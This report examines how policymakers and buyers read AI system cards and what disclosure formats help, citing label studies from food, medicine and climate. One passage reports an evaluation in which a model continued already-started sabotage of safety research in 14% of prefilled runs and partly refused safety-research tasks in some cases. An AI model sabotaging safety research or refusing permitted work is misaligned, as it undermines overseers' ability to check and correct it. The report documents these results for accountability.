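The best survey evidence on how many policymakers use AI comes from the consultancy Penta Group, which questioned 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that 27% said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. "Informs" could mean anything from checking a date to adopting a chatbot's opinion.

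The House of Representatives bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and about half are in use, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). These figures understate total chatbot use because staff may also use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staff members, who described using chatbots for speeches, constituents' letters, questions for hearings and amendments.

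Evidence about how congressional staff use chatbots to read reports is limited. Current and former staff told the Washington Examiner that they use them to summarize reports and simplify dense text. The *Template Congressional Office Generative AI Use Policy* lists "summarizing public documents and reports" among its recommended uses. House rules bar staff from entering sensitive material into chatbots, but system cards are public, so an aide can upload a whole card. Most of the people the Post interviewed did not know the rules.

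In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Congressional Record through AI-detection software, which flagged 25% of the documents submitted over three months. Aides who use AI to write probably use it to read too, but the figure measures only writing and depends on the detector's accuracy.

In June 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed a summary of a defence amendment that still contained a timestamp and the words "Claude responded:". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1641* (2026) records that the office used Claude for the summary but, according to Luna, not for the amendment itself. The incident doesn't show how common this practice is, because staff who delete such text go unnoticed. Luna estimated that "most staff use it". Nobody seems to have counted how many staff use a chatbot to read safety reports, or checked its answers against the reports.

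An aide who asks Claude to summarize an Anthropic system card is using Anthropic's product to describe Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic tests whether its models favour the company, and reports very low scores for Mythos 5 on the group of measures that includes this test. But Anthropic chose the test, and AI models did the scoring. Asking a rival developer's model for the same summary takes another minute and would help to expose any favouritism, though both models may leave out the same qualifications.

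### Specialists who read the cards

Human experts can compare system cards from several developers, which few officials have time to do. In June 2026, a centre at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to its summary, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark scores because these depend on Anthropic's internal tools, large computing budgets or configurations unavailable to the public. The other developers have similar problems. Anthropic gives more information than they do about contamination (leaked test questions), but it has stopped disclosing some details.

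A buyer who had only the newest card could not have noticed that it left out a detail from earlier cards. Many people choose models on colleagues' advice, so a careful comparison like this can also help buyers who never read it.

Simula's most serious criticism is that Anthropic reported declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Its main example comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos 5 as a research agent. In some runs, the testers wrote an opening in which the agent had already begun sabotaging safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14% of these runs, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In runs without such an opening, Mythos 5 never sabotaged the research.

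The criticism is fair on this point. Anthropic's executive summary describes Mythos 5's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and does not mention the result, so someone who read only the summary would not know there was a problem. Simula's article is also incomplete. It says Mythos 5 is "about seven times more likely" than older models to compromise safety research, but that ratio is a comparison with Mythos Preview, and the article doesn't explain that the testers had started the sabotage. A reader could therefore think that Mythos 5 often sabotages research of its own accord.

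The institute's own account was more careful than either. The institute called the increase "noteworthy" because a model that drifts into bad behaviour in real use might persist in it. But it was uncertain what the result implied, since the model may never encounter such an opening outside a test. It also found that Mythos 5 partly refused to help with safety research in 7.2% of cases, about half the rate of Mythos Preview, an improvement that Simula's article does not mention.

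The article's other examples are weaker. Simula includes a decline in handling self-harm among the quietly reported results, but Anthropic acknowledges that decline in its executive summary. Simula also reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective against prompt injection, but the results were mixed. Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark and came between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer use.

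Simula also criticized a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying users. Anthropic had changed the safeguard on 11 June, before Simula's article appeared, to send such requests to an Opus model. Expert reviews, like the card, can go out of date within days.

Experts also choose what to cover with their usual readers in mind. Mowshowitz, who reviews most major system cards, says in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that he will "gloss over" what has not changed much. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* he again focuses on changes, assumes some familiarity with system cards, and advises confused readers to ask an AI model. This suits people who follow every release, but a first-time buyer also needs to know about old weaknesses. A fault that persists through three releases may appear only in the first review.

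Reviewers who work from a model's card depend on the results testers could provide. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, so the card cannot include a pre-release result from the institute to compare with the 14%.

Reviews are still useful for finding which parts of a card to check. An aide alarmed by Simula's "seven times" could use the contents page of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card to find the section on the institute's tests, in the alignment chapter. That section is about two and a half pages long and explains who began the sabotage.

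## How much to disclose, and what readers make of gaps

Simula could criticize Mythos 5 for continuing sabotage in 14% of runs only because Anthropic had published the result in its 319-page card, where an aide could also check the criticism. A one-page label would probably have left the result out, but an aide would read the whole label. Regulators of food, medicine and privacy have faced this choice between long and short disclosures for decades, and there are good arguments for both.

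### The argument for full disclosure

1. Readers need different facts, and nobody can tell in advance which result will matter to whom.
2. Whoever shortens a report decides what to leave out. That is usually the developer, who wants people to use the model.
3. Readers can skip a result they don't need, but they can't recover one that the developer never published.
4. Developers should therefore publish all their results and methods, apart from details that would help an attacker.

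The interviews about FactSheets showed that buyers want different things. A developer's summary can also leave out an important result, as Anthropic's did with the sabotage result.

This argument can hold despite evidence that officials don't read system cards, because it requires only that a few competent people read each card and pass on what they find. An AI assistant can also now search a card for anyone who knows what to ask.

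### The argument for a short label

1. People can weigh only a few facts when they make a decision.
2. Extra facts draw attention away from the important ones, so a longer report can lead to a worse decision.
3. For most decisions, it is possible to pick out the few facts that matter most.
4. If every developer reports those facts in the same format, buyers can compare models and notice gaps.
5. A short standard label will therefore lead to better decisions than a long report.

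Hibbard, Slovic and Jewett's *Informing Consumer Decisions in Health Care* describes a large body of research showing that people can use only a limited number of variables, although they usually ask for more information. In one study, Slovic asked expert horse-race handicappers to pick winners using 5, 10, 20 and then 40 pieces of information. The extra information made them more confident but no more accurate.

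The handicappers were experts and still became overconfident, so a specialist who studies a 200-page system card may also end up too sure of the conclusion. But extra detail may be more useful in a system card than in horse racing. The best five facts about a horse probably convey most of what the other 35 would add, whereas a reader may learn from a card's footnote that the tests used a safety filter the buyer won't get.

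A developer can satisfy both sides by publishing a full card with a label on the front. The two sides still disagree about what a regulator should require, who should choose the facts on the label, and whether buyers who have read the label make better decisions after reading the rest of the card.

### A market with ten AI systems

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026). A "lemon" is a product with faults that the buyer can't see before paying. Economists have argued since 1970 that lemons can ruin a market, because buyers who can't recognize quality won't pay for it.

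The researchers recruited 330 people online. Each made 30 yes-or-no decisions, ten each on whether a picture of skin showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. For every decision, participants could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins, worth about 10 cents, for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The ten systems were new each time, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

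Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Two cues could help people tell them apart: an accuracy score of roughly 90% or 65%, which represented a benchmark result, and a data quality rating, which represented how well the system would handle new cases. Good systems scored high on both. All the poor systems had a low data quality rating, but a third of them still had the high accuracy score, like a model that does well on a benchmark but badly in use.

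Each set of ten systems had three, six or nine poor ones. For each number, 50 people saw only the systems' names and another 50 also saw the accuracy scores. A seventh group of 30 people saw both cues, with nine poor systems out of ten.

The table's two middle columns follow from the make-up of each set, and the last column shows what the participants gained. The researchers expected people to get about 55% right on their own.

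| Poor systems out of ten | Right answers from a system picked at random | Right answers from a system picked for its high accuracy score | Participants' gain from seeing accuracy scores, in right answers per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

With six poor systems, using AI was worthwhile only for people who saw the accuracy score. They did not use AI more often than the others, but they chose better systems when they used it.

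The score helped least in the market with the most poor systems (nine), largely because three of the four high-scoring systems there were poor. People would have done best to stop using AI in this market, but those without the data quality rating still handed over about a third of their decisions. Erlei and colleagues say that people who saw the score chose poor systems 55 percentage points too often. They must be comparing these choices with something other than perfect use of the score, because someone who followed it perfectly would still have picked a poor system 75% of the time.

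The 30 people who saw both cues could identify the one good system with certainty, and they almost always chose it when they used AI, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to AI. On average, they earned 147 fewer coins than if they had delegated every decision, equivalent to about five right answers out of 30. Those figures imply that they were right only about half the time on the decisions they made themselves, no better than chance. The researchers suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control, or lingering distrust as explanations, but they didn't measure any of these.

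Erlei and colleagues conclude that regulators should prefer a few enforceable, easily understood facts to exhaustive detail. Their results partly support this, since a single imperfect score helped a great deal in the two better markets. But "full disclosure" in their study meant only two facts, which people could see by moving a mouse over a system's name. In the one market where the researchers tested both facts, people who saw them gained about three right answers per ten decisions, compared with 0.3 for people who saw only accuracy. This supports adding the right second fact to a label, but it doesn't show whether a 200-page card helps or harms.

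### From small bets to a public contract

Participants in the experiment without any cues learned very little about how common poor systems were, even with feedback after every decision. They overestimated the number of poor systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. The problem is probably worse for procurement officers, because an agency that buys a chatbot every few years has far less chance to learn from experience and so depends more on what the supplier discloses.

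The 58% figure doesn't apply as well to agencies, which either sign a contract or don't. The nearest equivalent would be a benefits office buying a good system that its staff then ignore in four cases out of ten. Institutions can also run a pilot, hire a specialist or write penalties into a contract, which the participants couldn't do. But officials have to answer to the public for a failure, which could make them even more reluctant to rely on AI.

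That reluctance is a mistake only if all errors are equally harmful, as they were in the experiment. Suppose a caseworker is wrong 45% of the time and an AI system 10% of the time. If each of the AI's errors does more than 4.5 times as much harm as one of the caseworker's, perhaps because nobody checks the AI's work, the office should keep the caseworker.

Rare and severe harms are a bigger problem. The poor systems in the experiment were wrong 85% of the time, which any office would notice within days. But if one of two equally accurate chatbots revealed a stranger's records in one conversation out of 10,000, accuracy scores wouldn't show the difference, and someone who tried the leaky one 30 times would have about a 0.3% chance of seeing a leak. Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that safety is harder to convey than accuracy because it depends on context, unusual cases and attackers, and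 that people might underestimate such risks even with full information.

### Privacy policies and hospitals

Like system cards, privacy policies are long, technical documents that companies write about their own products and hardly anyone reads. Kelley, Bresee and colleagues (2009) designed a privacy label modelled on the nutrition table on food packets and tested it in a laboratory with 24 people, who found information faster and more accurately with the label than with ordinary policies.

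The group's next study, conducted online, compared several formats, including the layered notice, which puts a short summary in front of the full policy. *Better Formats for Privacy Notices* (Crompton, 2010) reports that the standard table did best. Since a layered notice also starts with a short summary, the table's fixed layout may have helped more than its brevity. This matters for system cards, which already have a summary at the front but no common layout.

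Participants in these studies looked for particular facts, such as whether a company shares data. A buyer has the harder task of turning several facts into a judgement of risk.

A good label also achieves nothing if companies don't use it honestly. In the 1990s, privacy specialists developed P3P, a standard for publishing privacy policies in a form that web browsers could read. By 2010, according to Crompton, most websites ignored or abused it. Cranor, who worked on both label studies, writes in *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (2013) that the enthusiasm for newer proposals reminded her of the discussions in the 1990s. She supports standard notices but does not think they are enough.

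The best evidence that extra facts do harm comes from research on hospital ratings. *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2007) reports three experiments in which 303 working-age adults chose between hospitals. In the first, people who received less information better understood the important facts about cost and quality, and were more likely to choose a better hospital. In the second, more people chose a better hospital when the researchers made only the most important measure easier to judge. In the third, people did better when higher numbers always meant better care. The effects were particularly strong among people less comfortable with numbers.

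Similarly, IESE Insight's *The role of information in choosing the right hospital* reports that having all the information did not guarantee an informed choice in a year-long British study that used focus groups and online experiments.

These results support the short label only if somebody can pick out the right facts, because the researchers had decided beforehand which facts were important and which hospital was better. A bad selection could do as much damage as clutter.

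The advice to make higher numbers mean better also has a drawback for safety reports. A developer following it would report two models' attack success rates of 1% and 2% as resistance rates of 99% and 98%. Readers would be less likely to mistake a bad score for a good one, but they might overlook that the second model fails twice as often as the first.

### Warnings on food

In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a box for the front of food packets. It would rate saturated fat, sodium and added sugar as low, medium or high, and give each as a percentage of a daily value. *Efficacy of front-of-package nutrient labels designed for mandatory implementation in the USA* (Lemmon, Grummon and colleagues, 2026) compared this box with three alternatives and with no label. The study randomly assigned people to one of these five conditions and analysed results from 13,929 adults.

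| Label | Identified the healthiest of three products | Identified the least healthy | Chose a snack high in fat, sodium or sugar, compared with no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 35.5% | |
| The FDA's box | 83.4% | 80.7% | 5.3 points fewer |
| Box without percentages, "High" in red | 88.8% | 84.0% | 8.0 points fewer |
| One label listing everything that is high | 79.6% | 78.8% | 6.1 points fewer |
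| A separate warning for each thing that is high | 84.6% | 82.3% | 13.0 points fewer |

Separate warnings changed people's choices the most and were the quickest to use. People compared products about half a minute faster with them than with the FDA's box. Lemmon and colleagues therefore recommend labels that show only high levels. But the box with "High" in red did best on understanding, by a small margin. A health agency that wants people to eat less sugar has good reason to prefer the warnings, but someone designing a safety report to help buyers judge risk accurately should look first at the understanding results.

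However, people rated a sugary soft drink as healthier when it carried the red box. On a scale from 1 (very unhealthy) to 7 (very healthy), they rated it 2.67 with the box, 2.04 with separate warnings and 1.84 with no label. The drink contains little fat or sodium, so its box had two "Low" ratings beside the red "High", and these good ratings seem to have partly cancelled out the bad one. A safety label could have the same effect if it rated a model's risk as low for weapons, low for manipulation and high for prompt injection. The benefits office, whose chatbot reads documents from strangers, might be reassured by two ratings that hardly concern it.

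Another American trial weakens the case for warnings as the best design. In *Nutrition Info and Other Front-of-Package Labels and Simulated Food and Beverage Purchases*, 5,636 adults shopped with different labels. Those whose labels rated each food from least to most healthy bought healthier food than those who saw the FDA's box. Lemmon and colleagues did not test that kind of label, which resembles a letter grade and has the same weaknesses.

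All these food labels are based on decades of research into diet and on daily limits that apply to every manufacturer. AI developers set their own thresholds, so "high" might mean different things on different companies' labels.

Choosing which facts to include would also be difficult. *Building Trust* (2026) asked 159 people in Michigan what a label on medical AI should contain. After a five-and-a-half-hour session, each participant divided 21 votes among ten items. Privacy came first with 500 votes, but the fifth item received 410, and many participants said that everything on the list was important. These were patients considering only medical AI, whereas the buyers of a general-purpose model include hospitals, games studios and benefits offices, so one short label would probably leave out something that each needs. A separate label for each kind of use, such as chatbots for the public,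 would be easier to keep short.

### What the public record leaves out

Long reports have gaps too. Reuel and colleagues used the Evaluation Cards website they built to audit about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to repeat it, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. If that limit is too low, a model may be cut off and lose marks for a question it could have answered.

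| What the audit found | Share |
|---|---|
| Results that lack at least one basic setting | 96.5% |
| Results that lack the maximum answer length | 95.6% |
| Results that lack the temperature | 93.9% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |

No result from tests of agents described the agent's plan and limits. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers gave none of the basic settings, while outsiders gave an average of 16.6% of them.

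A score can be correct even if its publisher never mentions the temperature, and some current models don't let testers choose one, so the 96.5% figure doesn't mean that those scores are unreliable. The website also collects its data automatically, so it may miss a setting that appears only in a footnote. Whether the safeguards were on and how many attempts an attacker had will usually matter more to a buyer than the temperature.

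The lack of scores from a second organisation is more troubling. Reuel and colleagues could compare different organisations' scores on the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. Different settings may explain many of these disagreements, but readers can't check this when the settings are unpublished. For the other 98.2% of pairs, readers don't know whether a second tester would get a different score.

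In the audit, developers were the only source of scores for 0.8% of safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% of agent benchmarks. The safety figure probably understates how often readers of a system card have only the developer's results, because many of the tests in a card, such as Anthropic's blackmail scenario, began as a developer's own tests and not as public benchmarks with scores from many sources.

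Readers also encounter claims with little or no supporting evidence. *From Claims to Compliance* (Mahule, ICML 2026) examined 412 claims from 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 reports from the benchmark project HELM, and rated on a three-point scale how well a reader could verify each one. It rated 38.1% well supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated, and the rest in between. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

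A developer that makes an unsubstantiated claim, such as "we tested the model extensively for harmful output", may be telling the truth, but readers can't distinguish it from a developer that tested very little. Public agencies had the same problem with suppliers' FactSheets. Mahule's figures describe a mixture of documents from many publishers, so they are a poor guide to any one leading developer's system card.

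### What silence means

Economists would tell a buyer who finds nothing about privacy leaks in a safety report to assume the worst. Suppose five developers have models that leak private data in 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of tests. Each can publish its true rate or say nothing, and buyers know that all five have run the tests.

If everyone stayed silent, buyers would expect the average, 3%. The developers with rates of 1% and 2% would do better by publishing. Buyers would then expect an average of 4% from the three that remained silent, so the developer with 3% would publish as well. That would leave an average of 4.5%, and the developer with 4% would publish too. Only the worst developer would gain nothing by publishing, and buyers could safely infer from its silence that its rate was 5%. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked, regulators would hardly need disclosure rules.

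Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people reason this way. In their game, one player knew a number and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The other player had to guess the number. The first earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate.

The players who knew the number tended to reveal it when it was good and withhold it when it was bad. Withholding a bad number helped them because many guessers were not suspicious enough when no number was revealed. The players who withheld numbers seem to have known this, because their expectations of how others would guess were accurate on average. The guessers were not suspicious enough when they did not get repeated feedback, and people buying a model usually don't get it either.

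Real buyers face a further difficulty. In the game, a silent player always knew the number, but a silent developer may never have run the test. Suppose that only half of developers test for leaks, and that buyers can't tell which. A developer with a bad result can then hide among those with no result. In the example, developers with rates of 1%, 2% and 3% would still publish. Those with 4% and 5% would stay silent, and a buyer should expect a silent developer's model to leak about 3.4% of the time. That is only slightly worse than the overall average of 3%, so even a perfectly logical buyer would underestimate the worst model's 5% rate.

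Some readers do notice gaps, as the policy specialists in Kawakami and colleagues' study did. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine learning experts judged summaries of research papers. When they didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a summary, they began to look for signs of AI instead of judging the science. Their trust rose when they were told that an AI had helped. The study was about authorship, not safety, and many of the participants already favoured disclosure, but the result suggests that a developer may lose more from an obvious gap than from an honest admission, at least with experts.

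When safety information is missing, laypeople may assume that someone has done the checks. Many participants in *Building Trust* assumed that someone would check an AI tool thoroughly before doctors used it, so they gave safety information a lower priority on the label. The researchers point out that current practice does not always justify this confidence. A council that buys a chatbot built on a famous developer's model could easily make the same assumption.

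An article on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. For safety reports, the simplest way would be to allow fewer gaps. A rule could list the tests that matter for a given use and require the developer to publish either a result or the words "not tested" for each one. Developers with bad results could then no longer pass as developers that hadn't run the test. A rule that covered only the tests a developer had chosen to run would be worse, because it would reward developers for avoiding tests they might fail. Research that Erlei and colleagues review found a similar problem in American health care, where public report cards influenced both patients and doctors but also led some providers to be selective about which patients they treated.

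This affects whether a warnings-only label would be safe to copy. Where the law requires such labels on food, a packet without a sugar warning is not high in sugar, because every manufacturer has to measure it. If a safety label has no warning about privacy leaks, the model may rarely leak, or nobody may have tested it. Until all developers have to run the same tests, a line reading "Revealing other people's records: not tested" would help the benefits office more than a blank space.

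## Layouts tested on decision makers

Labeling a missing result "not tested" might stop buyers from assuming the best about it, but nobody seems to have tried this on buyers. The same is true of most ideas for improving safety reports. Researchers in medicine, climate science and public administration have run experiments on how to present evidence. Some asked readers whether they liked a layout. Others checked whether readers understood it or decided differently because of it, and these results often didn't match readers' stated preferences.

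### Summary tables in medicine

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, recommends that each review include a one-page "summary of findings" table. The table lists the main outcomes, the size of the treatment's effect on each, and the quality of the evidence. Rosenbaum, Glenton and Oxman tested it in two randomized trials (*Summary of Findings tables in Cochrane reviews improved understanding and rapid retrieval*, 2010).

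In the first, 72 people at a workshop, mostly health professionals, read a review with or without the table. Of those with the table, 68% said the results for important outcomes were easy to find, compared with 40% of those without it. But when the researchers asked the group to work out the risk for treated patients, many got it wrong. The table gave only a difference, "9 fewer per 1,000", which readers had to subtract from another number. In *User Testing and Stakeholder Feedback*, Rosenbaum, Glenton and colleagues (2010) watched people use the table and also found that readers were confused about what the different numbers referred to.

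The team replaced the difference with the risk for treated patients and ran a second trial. This time 33 staff members from Cochrane groups answered questions about a review of compression stockings and blood clots.

| Question | Correct without the table (18 people) | Correct with the table (15 people) |
|---|---|---|
| What was the risk without stockings? | 44% | 93% |
| What was the risk with stockings? | 11% | 87% |
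| How confident were the review's authors? | 67% | 87% (could be chance) |
| Which outcomes were important? | 33% | 53% (could be chance) |

The paper's abstract gives the two group sizes the other way round, but the percentages are only possible if 15 people had the table. People took an average of 1.5 minutes to find the first answer with the table and 4 minutes without it.

These are large gains, especially for people who already knew how Cochrane reviews work, but the trial was small. The researchers had calculated that they needed 58 people per group but stopped early, partly because the effect looked so big. Stopping for that reason tends to exaggerate an effect. The failure in the first trial may be more useful for safety reports. "The filter cut successful attacks by 7 percentage points" has the same fault as "9 fewer per 1,000", and printing the rates with and without the filter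 would fix it.

Later trials had mixed results. Sharp, Baki and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats*, reviewed five trials, including both of Rosenbaum's, and counted three in which a new format improved understanding. That count is generous because one of the three, the first Rosenbaum trial, only asked people whether the findings were easy to understand, and 60% agreed with the table and 56% without it. New formats improved understanding in two of the four trials that tested it with questions.

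The other success was a trial by Carrasco-Labra and colleagues, in which 284 health professionals, guideline developers and researchers saw either Cochrane's existing summary table or a new version. The share who could work out a difference in risk was 63 percentage points higher with the new version. The two groups did not clearly differ on three of the seven questions. Both groups had a table, so the details of a table can affect understanding as much as having one does.

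In two studies, readers rated a new format more highly but understood no more from it. Buljan and colleagues compared an infographic with a plain-language summary. Patient representatives had a median score of 7 out of 10 on a knowledge test with either format, but rated the experience of reading the infographic at 33 out of 50 and the summary at 22.5. Doctors also preferred the infographic and learned no more from it. In Kenya, Opiyo and colleagues gave members of a medical guideline panel full reviews, reviews with a summary table, or a "graded-entry" version that puts a short summary before the detail. Panel members found the graded-entry version clearer and more accessible, but neither new format improved their understanding. The odds of a correct answer were, if anything, lower with the summary table (odds ratio 0.59, 95% interval 0.32 to 1.07).

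Petkovic, Welch and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*, looked for trials on people who make decisions for a health system or organisation and found six. They judged that summaries made little or no difference in the four trials that measured knowledge, understanding or beliefs, or in the two that measured whether people used the evidence. In one of those two, some staff at Canadian public health departments received seven emails linking to reviews and summaries about children's body weight, and others also had a specialist to help them apply the research.

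The review's conclusion about understanding may be too pessimistic, because it includes the Carrasco-Labra trial, which found large gains on some questions. The finding on use is harder to dismiss, because a health department needs money, staff and political support to act on a review, and a better table doesn't provide them. Similarly, a procurement officer with a preferred supplier and a deadline might understand a safety result better and still sign the same contract.

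### Drug facts boxes

Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch of Dartmouth Medical School designed a similar table for patients. Their drug facts box compares what happened, including side effects, to people in trials who took a drug and people who didn't. *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* (Wiencke) describes their two randomized trials of the box.

In one trial, 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one much better than the other. With the box, 70% correctly said that the better drug was "a lot more effective", compared with 8% of those who saw the standard small print. Woloshin told WFDD, a US radio station, that 68% of people with the box chose the better drug, against about 30% without it. The other trial had 219 participants, according to the health site The Doctor Will See You Now, and tested whether people could say how much a drug reduced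 the risk of a heart attack. The share who got it right was 72% with the box and 9% without it, and 65% of those without the box overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

Few layouts have performed this well, but the comparison favored the box. The standard small print lists risks and side effects but not how well the drug works, so people without the box had to guess. The trials show that giving people the numbers helps a great deal, but they can't separate out the effect of putting those numbers in a table.

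In *Risk communication in tables versus text*, Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) gave 2,305 people in the UK information about either antibiotics for ear infections or flu vaccination. Half saw a table called a fact box, and half saw the same facts and numbers in paragraphs. The researchers registered their hypotheses and tests in advance, so they couldn't pick the most favourable result afterwards.

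The table improved comprehension by 0.39 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of the table did better than about 65% of the people who read the text. The benefit was similar for people who were good with numbers and people who weren't. Six weeks later, the table's advantage in recall had shrunk to 0.12 standard deviations, so officials who read a table weeks before a vote should look at it again before voting.

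The table didn't change whether people would recommend the treatment to a relative, how informed they felt or how much they trusted the information. Brick and colleagues deliberately chose treatments with no clearly best option, so there was no reason for better understanding to push people towards either choice. The result might be different for a choice between a safe model and a dangerous one. Still, this is the fairest test of a table against text, and the table's effect was much smaller than the effects in the drug box trials.

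### Counts that keep the whole group in view

Suppose the benefits office runs a filter to detect attempts to access other residents' records. One conversation in a thousand contains such an attempt. The filter flags 90% of conversations with an attempt and 1% of conversations without one. If it flags a conversation, how likely is it that the resident was trying to access someone else's records?

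Many people would say 90%. The answer is easier to see in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from one starting group:

- Of 10,000 conversations, 10 contain an attempt, and the filter flags 9 of them.
- The other 9,990 are ordinary, and the filter flags about 100 of them.
- The filter therefore flags about 109 conversations, of which 9, or 8%, contain an attempt.

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage reported in 1995 that people solve problems that combine several rates more often when given counts instead of percentages. Counts are therefore a good choice when a reader has to do this, as with any monitor that raises alarms. The finding is a weaker reason to rewrite a single rate, since "2%" and "2 in 100" take about the same effort to read.

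The evidence on counts inside a summary table is thin. The Harding Center in Germany publishes fact boxes in natural frequencies, but *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* reports that a guideline on health information found only two small trials of fact boxes. Both were favourable, but the guideline made no clear recommendation. Brick and colleagues cite another study in which adding icon arrays (grids of small figures, some coloured in) to fact boxes made no difference to comprehension. They also advise against the "1 in N" format because people understand it poorly. In a table, risks of 1 in 50 and 1 in 400 would be easier to compare as 8 in 400 and 1 in 400.

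### Words with numbers beside them

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, expresses probabilities in words. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Its reports include a table of these definitions.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at a US university to interpret the probability words in 13 sentences, most of them taken directly from an IPCC report. Volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the report's writers had in mind, and the lowest and highest values that would fit. Some had no table defining the words, and some could open one whenever they wanted.

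| Phrase | Range agreed with the IPCC's, no guide | Range agreed with the IPCC's, table available |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 5% | 8% |

This measure is strict, because a volunteer's whole range had to fall within the official one. Even so, the table of definitions helped very little. A safety report that defines "low risk" in an appendix will probably do no better, particularly if readers have to look for the appendix.

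Other volunteers saw the range beside the word each time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu, Por and colleagues then repeated this comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes the results from almost 11,000 people. In every sample, readers took the words to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and adding the numbers brought their readings closer to the official ranges and helped them tell the phrases apart.

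Changing the definitions of probability words might also help. Budescu and others based new ranges on how Americans use the words, then tested them on answers from Australia and the UK. About 40% of the answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

These were members of the public, and policymakers may know the IPCC's vocabulary better. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped to draft one of the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, told Verma, Howgego and Padma of the science news site SciDev.Net that officials from 195 countries had understood the existing wording and that none had "raised any serious objection". But people who misread a familiar word don't realize it, so they have no reason to object. Only a test like Budescu's could show whether officials do better.

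For AI, the experiments suggest putting a numerical range next to labels such as "low" and "very low", which Anthropic uses for the risk from misaligned behaviour. This works only if the developer can defend the range. Catastrophes that have never happened leave no past cases to count, and an invented "below 1%" would be worse than "low" alone because it would look like a measurement. A developer without a defensible range could instead say what evidence would make it change the label.

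### Comparisons and calculators

The experiments closest to a policymaker's job concern decisions about spending. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact* reports that 192 US federal employees from 22 agencies took part in one such experiment in 2021. Toma and Bell (2022) describe the design in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*. Each employee read about six hypothetical programmes and gave the highest cost at which they would support each one. The programmes varied in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether they changed the outcome that mattered or only a step towards it.

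The researchers measured how strongly these valuations followed a programme's impact. A simple way to write the relationship is

value = k × impact^e,

where k is a constant and e is the elasticity. If e is 1, a programme with ten times the impact is worth ten times as much. If e is 0, impact makes no difference.

Without help, the employees' elasticity was 0.33. The researchers tried two aids. One showed two similar programmes side by side. The other, an "impact calculator", converted the total cost into an annual cost per person affected, using only numbers employees already had.

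| Layout | Elasticity | Increase in value for ten times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| One programme at a time | 0.33 | 2.1 times |
| With the impact calculator | 0.53 | 3.4 times |
| Two programmes side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times |

Both aids also worked on 500 members of the US public, who started from a lower elasticity of 0.21. Using the two together roughly doubled the gain.

A higher elasticity isn't always more accurate, because an official may have good reasons to value a small programme highly, such as when it helps people nobody else helps. But both aids changed valuations without adding facts, so some of the indifference to impact must have come from the difficulty of the arithmetic.

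A safety report could copy the calculator by asking buyers how many conversations they expect and turning each model's failure rate into failures a month. Nobody seems to have tested this kind of calculator. The inputs to Toma and Bell's version were correct by design, but a buyer might enter a failure rate from a test that doesn't match their product and get a precise, wrong answer. Both of Toma and Bell's aids made federal employees more certain of their valuations, and a buyer with the wrong rate would probably become more certain too.

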